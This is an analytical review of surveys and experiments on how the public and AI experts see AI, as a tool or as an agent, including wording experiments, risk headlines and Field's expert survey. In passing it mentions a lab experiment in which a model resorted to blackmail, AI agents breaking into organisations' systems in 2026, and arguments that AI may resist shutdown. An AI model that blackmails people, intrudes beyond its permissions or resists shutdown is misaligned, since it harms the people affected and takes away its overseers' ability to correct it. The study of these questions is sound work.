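People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Frequency of AI use, age, gender, ethnicity and the date together explained 12% of the variation in trust. The metaphor groups added 3 percentage points, and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence added 6 more, leaving nearly four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

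The study can't show that metaphors cause trust. People might trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because they already trust it, or a helpful experience with a chatbot might lead them to do both. Respondents also wrote their metaphor before they answered the questions about trust, and writing a word like "thief" may well have affected those answers. Metaphors can influence opinion, however. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a beast.

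Groups that trusted AI more did not always describe it in more human-like terms. Older people trusted AI more than younger people did and gave metaphors that were more human-like, but men trusted it more than women did and gave metaphors that were less so.

People's answers also depend on which AI system they have in mind. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities on their capacity to think and act (mental agency) and to feel. On average, they gave the AI systems low to moderate ratings for thinking and acting and very low ratings for feeling, but the ratings varied by system. They also rated the systems higher on moral agency than on mental agency. People can apparently blame a machine without believing it has much of a mind, so an angry answer about AI doesn't necessarily come from someone who sees AI as an agent.

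### Fears and hopes in people's own words

A metaphor for how AI works doesn't show what people fear about it. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Bogucka and colleagues (2025) asked 330 Americans about their fears directly. Participants, again from Prolific, matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. They first described AI as they would to a friend, then rated their fear and hope from 0 to 10 and wrote down what they feared and hoped for. They saw the opinions of well-known people in AI only afterwards, so nothing in the study had suggested particular fears to them.

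The researchers counted 144 mentions of lost jobs, 66 of irresponsible use, 55 of misinformation, 49 of AI becoming uncontrollable and 19 of AI gaining consciousness. Uncontrollable AI accounts for 10% of the 493 mentions in the published list of fears. If no participant mentioned the same fear twice, about 15% of them wrote about uncontrollable AI and 44% about jobs.

That 15% is far below the 63% of Americans who told YouGov that AI is at least somewhat likely to become impossible to control. The two figures are compatible, because people limited to 350 characters may leave out some of their fears.

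A later part of the same study supports this reading. Participants saw ten pairs of statements, drawn at random from a set of 40, and chose which of each pair they would want money spent on. "Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight" ranked third, and preventing AI from destroying humanity ranked sixth. The statement that AI should not slow down because of strict regulation came last. So the same people who seldom brought up control themselves ranked it near the top when it was offered as an option. But by then they had read at least five of the well-known people's opinions, which may have given them the idea.

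The 40 statements came from interviews with the 100 people Time magazine named the most influential in AI in 2023. The researchers call them "influencers", a group that includes executives, academics, artists and officials. The most frequent themes were lost jobs (13 mentions), loss of privacy (12) and irresponsible use (11), with a strong emphasis on regulation.

Moreira and colleagues conclude that the public fears AI getting out of control, while influencers emphasise regulation, seemingly to deflect attention from making money. Their data don't support much of this. Uncontrollable AI came fourth among the public's fears, and lost jobs came first in both groups. The influencers must also have raised the danger of uncontrollable AI, since the statements about oversight and the destruction of humanity came from their interviews. There is also no evidence of a motive in the interviews.

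The comparison is also uneven, because the public answered a survey while the influencers spoke to journalists who tailored the conversation to each person's achievements. A chief executive who talks to Time about wildfire insurance may be worried about something else.

The ranking results are more useful. Influencers under 38 had the priorities closest to the public's, followed by academics, and older influencers were furthest away. Billionaires also differed from the public, saying more about productivity and leisure than about job losses.

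The researchers' software sorted the participants' descriptions of AI into four groups. 132 described a system for making predictions, 41 a time-saving assistant, 81 a human-like companion, and 76 a force that disrupts jobs and society. The split between the first two groups and the last two was almost even, at 173 to 157. The software had to put every description into one of the four groups, so the borders between them are rough.

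People who saw AI as only a tool for predictions were less hopeful about it than those who thought it could transform things. Some people may be gloomy about AI because they think it can't do much.

### Describing the same AI as a tool or as an agent

Critics of AI journalism often object to anthropomorphic language, which gives human traits to something that isn't human, as when a model "thinks" or "decides". They argue that it makes software seem like a person and so misleads the public about what it can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

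The researchers made two versions of each published article, keeping the facts the same. In one, the AI was the one acting, often with a verb that people normally use for humans, as in "AI is crafting content". In the other, people used the AI as an instrument, or the verb was more mechanical, as in "AI is being used to produce content". This comes close to describing the same system as an agent in one version and a tool in the other.

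Between January and May 2026, 900 Americans without a background in computer science each read a randomly assigned packet of three articles, seven or eight pages in all. Two packets covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two covered recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix. A fifth, called "Doomsday", covered the dangers of AI and included an Anthropic report on experiments in which its model resorted to blackmail. The researchers dropped everyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people.

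Participants rated three statements about losing control of AI before reading and three others afterwards. The first three were that AI can influence people's opinions, that humans may rely on it too much, and that it may become harder to override. The other three were that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, that it may do harm humans can't control, and that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Participants were told that the statements concerned the AI's own behaviour, not its developers' intentions.

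These are the average ratings on the five-point scale, where a higher number means more agreement that humans may lose control:

| Packet | Readers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, AI as agent | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, AI as tool | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, AI as agent | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, AI as tool | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
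| Doomsday | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Every group's average fell because the later statements were stronger. Fewer people will agree that AI may become impossible to turn off than that it can influence opinions. The fall therefore doesn't show that reading calmed people down, and only the differences between groups are informative.

The effect of the wording is the change among people who read the agent version minus the change among people who read the tool version, averaged over the two technologies:

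(−0.29 − 0.75)/2 − (−0.41 − 0.69)/2 = +0.03 points.

That effect is very small. The p-values Hou and colleagues report imply a margin of error of roughly 0.11 points, so the true effect probably lies between −0.08 and +0.14.

The researchers relied on Bayes factors, which compare how well two assumptions predict the data. The results on fears of losing control were about seven times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had one. Wording also had no clear effect on any of the other twelve outcomes, such as whom people blame for harm and whether they expect AI to replace doctors.

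A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expected, and here they treated half a point on the five-point scale as small but meaningful. That seems like a large effect to expect from changing a few verbs. When they assumed effects half that size, the evidence for "no effect" on fears of losing control fell below their threshold for both technologies. For language models alone, the agent wording raised the rating by 0.12 points, with a margin of about 0.15, so an effect of a quarter of a point is still possible. The experiment does rule out the claim that describing a model as "thinking" markedly changes readers' opinions of AI.

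### What people have in mind when they answer

The table contains a much bigger difference, for which Hou and colleagues report no test. The average fell by 0.35 points among people who read about language models and by 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. This 0.37-point gap is more than three times the margin of error, and the groups started out almost level. More readers of the language-model packets failed the comprehension test (63 of 400, against 19 of 400), so the groups are not perfectly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

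The statements mentioned only "AI systems", so everyone answered the same questions. People who had just spent half an hour on film recommendations presumably found it harder to imagine an AI that nobody can switch off. When a poll question is about AI in general, respondents choose their own example.

The Doomsday packet clearly changed other opinions. Its readers rated AI's impact on society 0.40 points lower than before, on an identically worded question, and they lost confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues call the result for loss of control inconclusive, but they base this on comparing the group's answers to the milder statements with its answers to the stronger ones. Doomsday readers ended up about 0.2 points more worried than readers about language models and nearly 0.6 points more worried than readers about recommendations. The 0.2-point gap is only moderately reliable because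 the Doomsday group had just 97 people.

Changing what a text claims about AI therefore seems to matter more than changing its verbs. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, they described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

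An autonomous AI in this sense is close to the AI of the agent view, because self-government usually means choosing according to one's own desires, values or goals. Reading about a single autonomous AI made people see AI in general as more threatening. Sentience had a weaker and less consistent effect on perceived threat, but it did more than autonomy to make people see the AI as having a mind and care about how others treat it.

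Participants tended to assume that an AI described as sentient was also autonomous, more than they assumed that one described as autonomous was sentient. So a news story about a chatbot with feelings may lead readers to suppose that it also has plans, even if the story doesn't say so.

These results are consistent with Hou and colleagues' null result. "The model decides" is an everyday figure of speech, and most readers presumably take it no more literally than "the printer refuses to cooperate". But a statement that an AI governs itself gives readers new information, and those who believe it have a reason to feel threatened.

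Descriptions of autonomy made people feel more threatened but had no effect on the policies they supported. However, an older experiment that Pauketat and colleagues cite found that describing robots as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research, so it's still unclear whether such descriptions affect policy views.

### Do stories about catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Other critics of alarming coverage say that stories in which AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity distract the public from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British.

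Three groups of participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in how sensational they sounded.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Relative to the length of the scale, the increase in the third experiment was 6% on the five-point scale and 3% on the ten-point scale.

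If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, it rose slightly, by 0.18 points. The second experiment provides the best evidence for distraction. People rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the drop was just short of significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, there was an increase of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. In every group of that experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

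So worry about one danger does not seem to reduce worry about another, at least within a single person. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this result but points out that it leaves open what happens in institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a ministry with ten AI specialists has to decide what they work on. If dramatic stories influence that decision, they could crowd out work on other problems without changing survey answers.

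### From one session to years of news

None of these experiments directly asked people whether future AI will be a tool or an agent. The closest item is the statement that humans may no longer be able to turn AI off, which Hou and colleagues averaged with two others. All three contain the word "may", and agreeing with any of them counts as worry, so people who tend to agree with every statement will look worried.

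This indirect evidence suggests that people's answers depend little on whether a text describes AI as deciding something or people as using AI to decide it. They depend more on which system people have in mind and what they have just read about its dangers. These shifts in answers were mostly a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale. Shifts of that size could change a headline percentage by moving a fair number of people from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree", without many people switching from one view of AI to the other.

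Nobody knows how long the shifts last. Participants in the wording experiment answered straight after reading, and the whole task took 38 minutes on average.

People also read news differently outside an experiment, so a single article should have less effect on them. Participants read seven pages carefully because otherwise they would not be counted or, in some cases, paid. Newspaper readers skip most articles about AI, choose ones that suit their opinions and hear opposing views from relatives.

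Repeated exposure could have a larger effect than a single session. By 2026, Americans had spent years reading about models that think, learn and decide, so one more packet of articles, with or without such wording, could hardly change their views much. The wording could therefore have had a large effect in the past even if an experiment finds none today. We can't estimate that effect by multiplying the result of one session by the number of articles a person has read, because the hundredth article may have no effect.

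The metaphor study followed opinion for more than a year, but everyone in the country was exposed to the news and the new chatbots at the same time, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Field's survey of AI experts also included a reading, but the experiments on wording and headlines recruited members of the public, and experts may respond to a text differently.

A better test would randomly assign people to receive different news digests for a year, then question them again months after the last one. It would cost far more than a short Prolific survey, and some participants would stop reading the digests before the year ended.

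## A survey that found a tool view and an agent view among experts

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts asked directly whether future AI will be a tool, unlike the experiments on wording and headlines. Later writers have treated the survey's two clusters of beliefs as two camps of people, a stronger claim than the data can support.

### Who took part and what they answered

Field ran the survey during a summer fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents counted as experts if they had either a master's-level understanding of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, or at least a year in a relevant job. This bar was low, and even academic researchers, the most experienced group, had a median of only about five years' experience. Field sent 1,090 emails, and the 10% response rate is an estimate because some respondents heard about the survey in other ways.

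Respondents said how well they knew some technical terms and rated nine statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then read a short text and rated statements again.

Field took the statements from interviews that the researcher Vael Gates held with 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked the researchers what they thought, and Field chose the most popular objections. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists similar objections, including "AI Can be Just a Tool" and "We can Always just Turn it Off". It also lists the objection that a drive for self-preservation has to be programmed in. Field's version is the opposite claim, that such drives will emerge spontaneously, so agreeing with it means accepting that the danger exists.

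These are the results for six of the nine statements, slightly shortened:

| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
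| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

Other statements said that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks.

Even for a random sample of 111 people, the margin of error for the figures in the middle of the table would be about 9 percentage points. The scale had a neutral midpoint, so the 35% for the off switch doesn't mean that the other 65% think AI will resist being turned off.

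Field asked about the two parts of the tool view separately, which few pollsters do. Since 35% agreed with the statement about the off switch, at most 35% can have agreed with both parts, and the true share is probably lower.

The 77% agreed with a claim about what researchers should do, which does not mean they hold the agent view. An expert who gives catastrophe a 2% chance could easily agree with that claim.

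### How many safety researchers answered?

Field divided respondents into academics, people in industry and AI safety researchers. All three groups largely agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and they gave similar answers on AI welfare.

The averages for safety researchers need particular caution because they probably come from only seven people. Field published average ratings by profession, and every average for this group is a multiple of one seventh, such as 2.14, 2.29 or 2.43. Seven people giving whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 would always produce averages like these. If there had been 14 people, about half the averages should have fallen between the sevenths. The group's size is an inference from the arithmetic, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

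In a group of seven, one respondent switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" moves the average by 4/7, or 0.57 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, which is typical for a five-point scale, the average has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.9 points. The group's averages are therefore nearly useless for estimating what safety researchers in general believe, and small differences from the other professions' averages are not evidence that the professions disagree.

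### Two clusters of beliefs, or two groups of people?

Field found the clusters by correlating the answers to each pair of statements and linking pairs with a correlation of 0.25 or more. The tool cluster contains the statements that future AIs will be tools, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. The key statements in the agent cluster are that self-preservation drives will emerge and that researchers should be concerned.

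Some of these views predictably go together, because people who think the risks are overstated have less reason to tell researchers to worry about them, whatever they think about machines having goals.

A correlation of 0.25 is also modest. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for:

0.25² = 0.0625,

or about 6%. And links of this size don't add up to a tight cluster. If statement A correlates at 0.25 with B, and B correlates at 0.25 with C, then A and C may not correlate at all.

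More importantly, Field grouped statements rather than people. Height and weight correlate much more strongly than 0.25, but most people are somewhere in the middle rather than in a tall, heavy group or a short, light one. Likewise, the same two clusters of statements would appear even if AI experts were spread along a line from "definitely a tool" to "definitely an agent", with most of them near the centre.

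The percentages in the table show that many respondents belonged fully to neither side. 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned. So at least

37% + 77% − 100% = 14%

agreed with both, although the statements come from opposite clusters. That is about 16 of the 111 people, and it is the minimum. The real overlap could be as high as 37%.

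To find out whether there are two camps, a researcher could add up each respondent's answers into a single score and look at how the scores are distributed. Two humps with a dip between them would suggest two camps, and a single hump would suggest a continuum. Telling these apart reliably would require a larger sample than Field's, unless the camps were very far apart.

The safest description of the result is that experts who give one tool-like answer are somewhat more likely to give another. The idea of two camps has spread anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which tries to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, credits Field with identifying "two polarized camps" among experts. This stronger reading is understandable, because Field does write of "distinct worldviews".

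### Wanting AGI soon

One of the strongest links in the data was between respondents' technical beliefs and when they thought we should build AGI. The answer options ranged from developing more powerful systems "as fast as possible" to never building AGI, and respondents at these two extremes differed clearly in their technical beliefs. Preferred timing also correlated strongly with how seriously respondents took the risk.

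This question is about what people want, so the link may run in either direction. Someone who is sure the off switch will work has little reason to wait. But someone who badly wants AGI, for their career or in the hope that it will cure diseases, also has a motive to believe the switch will work. General trust in technology could also drive both answers.

### Does the tool view come from not knowing the research?

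Field's most contentious claim is that scepticism about AI safety may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The survey asked about four terms from that research:

| Term | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI as it becomes more capable than people | 23% |
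| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% |

In the abstract, Field describes the 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence. That must be too low, because Field reports elsewhere that 63% were unfamiliar with the term, leaving 37% who knew at least something about it.

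The biggest gap was over the claim that we can always just turn AI off. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. If everyone answered both questions, the familiar group had about 26 people, four of whom agreed. The 26-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, so it is probably real but could be from 9 to 43 points.

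Familiarity with instrumental convergence made less difference. Among those who knew the concept, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. This 12-point gap could easily be chance, since the margin of error is about 21 points. That is a problem for Field's explanation, because instrumental convergence is the concept most directly relevant to whether AI will want to preserve itself.

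Familiarity with instrumental convergence also correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. In other words, people who knew the concept were a little less dismissive. But

(−0.23)² ≈ 0.053,

so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief, and 95% has to do with something else. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.05 and −0.40. Field's conclusion says that lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern, which is too strong a word for −0.23. Four terms and the five key statements also make 20 possible pairs, and about one of those would look statistically significant by chance alone.

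Even a solid correlation wouldn't show why the two go together. One likely reason is that people who worry about losing control of AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and then learn the vocabulary on the job. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less motivation to enter the field.

If all seven of Field's presumed safety researchers knew scalable oversight and none of them agreed about the off switch, removing them would leave 19 people in the familiar group, of whom four (21%) agreed. The gap between that and the other group's 41% would be 20 points, with a margin of error of about 21 points, so it would no longer be clearly distinguishable from chance. This rough calculation assumes the worst case for Field's claim, but that case isn't far-fetched.

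Outside safety research, too, people may form their beliefs about AGI before they read about its risks. An engineer who thinks that current methods will never lead to AGI has little reason to study how to control it. Gates's interviews fit this account. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, which analyses them, found that believing AGI will happen at all was "approximately a prerequisite" for being concerned about its risks.

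And some experts know the arguments well and reject them. In 2021 Yampolskiy already listed ignorance of the literature among the causes of scepticism, and wrote that it is "difficult for a sharp mind" to study the best work and remain unconvinced. But the same paper quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who understands the argument behind instrumental convergence and rejects it. In that argument, a robot told to fetch coffee works out that it can't do so if someone turns it off, so it prevents this. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build such a robot and extremely stupid not to give it safeguards. Yampolskiy thinks this reply ignores research showing that such drives do arise.

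Some of Field's respondents gave reasons of this kind. One wrote that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that today's language models have no motivations of their own. Another didn't think neural techniques, including language models, could ever produce AGI.

### Evidence from people who had just heard the arguments

Gates's interviews are a better test of the ignorance theory than Field's survey, because the interviewer explained each argument before asking about it. Around 57 of the 97 researchers had never heard of AI alignment. Of those, 30 (about 53%) still accepted at some point that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous, compared with roughly 62% of those who had heard of alignment.

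The gap was larger for the argument that AI will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes the overall link between prior familiarity and acceptance as weak but fairly robust. The researchers who rejected the shutdown argument mostly said that nobody would design an AI's objective that way, or that human oversight would prevent it. Both objections dispute the argument's premises, and Field plays down this kind of disagreement.

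A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found no link between familiarity and people's initial views. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, attendees who had heard little about the arguments gave much the same probability of catastrophe as those who knew them well.

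The talk changed that. Nine of the 15 attendees who had previously heard only a little raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. Afterwards, the people with the least prior knowledge were the more worried group, the reverse of what Field found.

Neither result carries over easily to AI experts in general. People who attend a talk with that title are already interested in the danger, and the median attendee put it at 40 to 60% beforehand. The audience didn't include the uninterested people who know nothing about the arguments, and who may be behind Field's correlation. Soares gave the talk and was also an author of the study. Still, the talk suggests that newcomers can change their minds quickly when someone makes the case in person.

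Those who worry about AI can face the same accusation of ignorance. Grace (2017) describes a survey that asked machine learning researchers how far people's concerns about AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Field's data also offer a little support for this accusation, since concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the concepts and engineering of machine learning. But both this correlation and the one for sceptics are weak, so it would be better not to conclude that worriers know too little about how AI works or that sceptics have read too little about safety.

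### The reading experiment

Field also tried to change respondents' minds. Each was randomly assigned one of four readings, including a control, that took less than five minutes. The readings included an excerpt on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of AI risk by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a mainstream media article. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

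Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not enough for Field to establish that the readings had any effect. Field takes the lack of a clear effect as evidence that experts hold robust and coherent worldviews.

The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the five-point scale, a comparison between two texts would have a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Hoes and Gilardi needed thousands of participants to detect shifts of 0.25 to 0.28 points from headlines, and Field's experiment would most likely have missed effects of that size. Another 24 people dropped out before the final part. If some left because the text annoyed them, the remaining respondents would be more receptive than the original group.

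The written comments suggest that a short text may fail with experts because some of them understand the argument and think it is bad. Several respondents criticized extending a trend line into the future. One pointed out that if transistors kept shrinking forever as they have in the past, they would end up smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics.

A longer conversation may work better. Five to six months after Gates's interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. But there was no control group, and participants may have said the conversation mattered because they liked the interviewer. A lasting effect also doesn't necessarily mean that they became more worried.

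### Has anyone repeated the survey?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have asked a new sample of experts about Field's statements. The most similar surveys ask different questions. For example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asks for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Someone could answer 5% while holding either the tool view or the agent view.

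For a follow-up study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They had invited 182. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Participants generally expected AI to change gradually from an assistant or tool into an autonomous developer of AI, but disagreed about what would happen after that.

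In that picture, the same technology is first a tool and later an agent. An expert who holds it might agree that the AIs of 2027 will be tools but disagree that those of 2040 will be, and Field's statement about "future AIs" doesn't specify a date. An AI could also be an autonomous developer without having goals of its own, so the interviews don't show that these researchers hold the agent view.

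In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked more than 100 national security practitioners about losing control of advanced AI. A majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. Respondents disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. These results can't confirm or refute Field's clusters, because the respondents came from a different profession and answered different questions, and the Future of Life Institute supported the work.

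Field's respondents also answered before AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations in 2026. An expert who agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs" may be less sure now, or may point out that people did stop the agents in the end. Finding out would require asking the same nine questions again, ideally of several hundred respondents, including far more than seven safety researchers.

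## Large surveys of AI researchers compared with the public

Field's survey had 111 respondents, but two other surveys had thousands. A team at University College London (UCL) analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Neither team asked whether future AI will be a tool, so their results bear on the tool and agent views only indirectly.

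Both surveys are also out of date. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that even the UCL researchers answered before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem step by step before replying.

### How UCL found its researchers

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues built their own list of AI researchers because no register exists. They collected 43,325 AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and identified 165,226 authors. They emailed 99,516 of them, picked at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment.

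The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey:

7,595 / 99,516 ≈ 7.6%.

5,318 people completed the survey, or 5.3% of those invited. The team kept only the responses from people who had ticked a consent box, which left 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited.

With 4,260 answers, chance would shift a percentage by at most 1.5 points either way. But about 95% of the people invited did not finish the survey, so self-selection could distort the results far more.

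The sample includes scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it, as well as people who build it. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men. They came from 92 countries, with the largest share (25%) from the US. The survey was only in English, and just 8% of respondents worked in China. Industry and government together made up only 23% of the sample, so people at the companies that build the most advanced AI may have been a small part of it.

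### Is AGI inevitable?

The UCL team asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The question did not define AGI or specify a date, so someone expecting it in 2030 and someone expecting it in 2300 could both agree.

Researchers who agree may also doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The same researchers could be in both majorities if they expect AGI to come some day from a method that nobody has invented yet.

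Researchers who consider AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were a minority even so. Across the whole sample, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew. If every supporter of speed also believed in the inevitability of AGI, that would still leave

51% − 29% = 22%

of all respondents who think AGI is coming and don't want to rush.

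As with Field's respondents, causation may run in either direction. Delay seems pointless if AGI is coming anyway, but people who are excited about AGI may like to think that nothing can stop it.

The two groups also worry about different things. Asked for their greatest worry about AI, 10% of those who don't think AGI is inevitable named hype, compared with 2% of those who do. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, was the greatest worry for 1% of the first group and 5% of the second. Both differences are much too large to be due to chance, even given how many categories of worry the team compared.

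Some people who are relaxed about losing control of AI are unenthusiastic about the technology and worry about hype. Capability sceptics, who doubt that AGI is near or inevitable, may dismiss the danger because they think the machines don't work well enough to be dangerous. One respondent worried most that people don't realise current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods".

### Risks and benefits

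O’Donovan and colleagues borrowed some of their questions from surveys of the British public, including the Office for National Statistics survey of 2023. These are the answers side by side:

| View of AI | AI researchers (2024) | British public (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are greater | 54% | 14% |
| Risks and benefits are equal | 33% | 43% |
| Risks are greater | 9% | 28% |

The paper combines the first two rows and reports that 87% of researchers and 57% of the public think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks. This makes the two groups look closer than they are, because researchers were nearly four times as likely as the public to think the benefits outweigh the risks.

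Members of the public who chose the middle answer may not have carefully weighed the risks against the benefits. Although 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, only 28% thought the risks were greater than the benefits. If the same people answered both questions, at least 8% saw no benefit but didn't say the risks were greater. Some of them presumably expect little from AI either way. Fewer than 1% of researchers saw no possible benefit.

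Researchers and the public agreed much more about specific harms. Both groups most often picked disinformation (77% of researchers), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). The fourth most common choice was a decline in social contact among researchers and worse customer service among the public.

A perfectly obedient AI could cause all of these harms. But respondents chose them from a preset list, and a list that stresses today's problems will make both groups seem to worry mainly about those.

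The researchers also came from all over the world, while the public respondents came from one country and answered up to a year earlier. The team found that researchers based in the UK didn't differ much from the rest, so nationality probably explains little of the gap.

On one policy question, the apparent difference comes mostly from people without an opinion. 47% of academic researchers said AI companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train their models on a text or image, compared with 37% of the British public in another survey. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", against 5% of researchers. Among those who gave an opinion, the shares are almost identical:

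47 / 95 ≈ 49% of academics and 37 / 75 ≈ 49% of the public.

### What researchers think of the public

The UCL team also asked what role researchers would give the public. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the team's earlier report on the same survey, reports that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public. They assume that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, and that more education would increase trust.

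About 5% of researchers (some 200 people) named, in their own words, the public's poor understanding of AI as their greatest worry. Only 0.1% (about four people) named a lack of public involvement in decisions about AI. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Similar shares of researchers in universities, companies and the public sector thought that most people don't understand the risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

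AI Impacts had found something similar in 2023, when it asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", a combined 55%, compared with 59% the year before. AI Impacts didn't specify whose concerns it meant, so some respondents may have been thinking of journalists or of colleagues in AI safety.

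The deficit model is a doubtful explanation of public concern. O'Donovan and colleagues note that social scientists have long found it flawed for other technologies. In the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the researcher Modhvadia cites work by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes in which members of the public had nuanced views about AI's possible effects on society that didn't depend on knowing the technical details. In the American polls, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about extinction than everyone else, which also doesn't fit the model well.

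The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports that researchers still want the public involved, but downstream, helping to decide how people use finished systems, rather than upstream, helping to decide what researchers study and companies build. With a hospital's diagnostic software, patients would be involved downstream if they helped decide whether doctors may overrule it, and upstream if they helped choose which diseases it should detect.

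This preference makes sense for someone who holds the tool view, because if AI does only what people tell it to, the important decisions are about how to use it. But if AI might develop goals of its own, the most important decision could be whether to build it, and the public would need a say before that happens. The view of the 51% who call AGI inevitable leaves the public even less to decide, since it implies that AGI will arrive however people vote.

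A majority of researchers thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. Two-thirds also agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do.

### Few researchers put extinction first, but many think it possible

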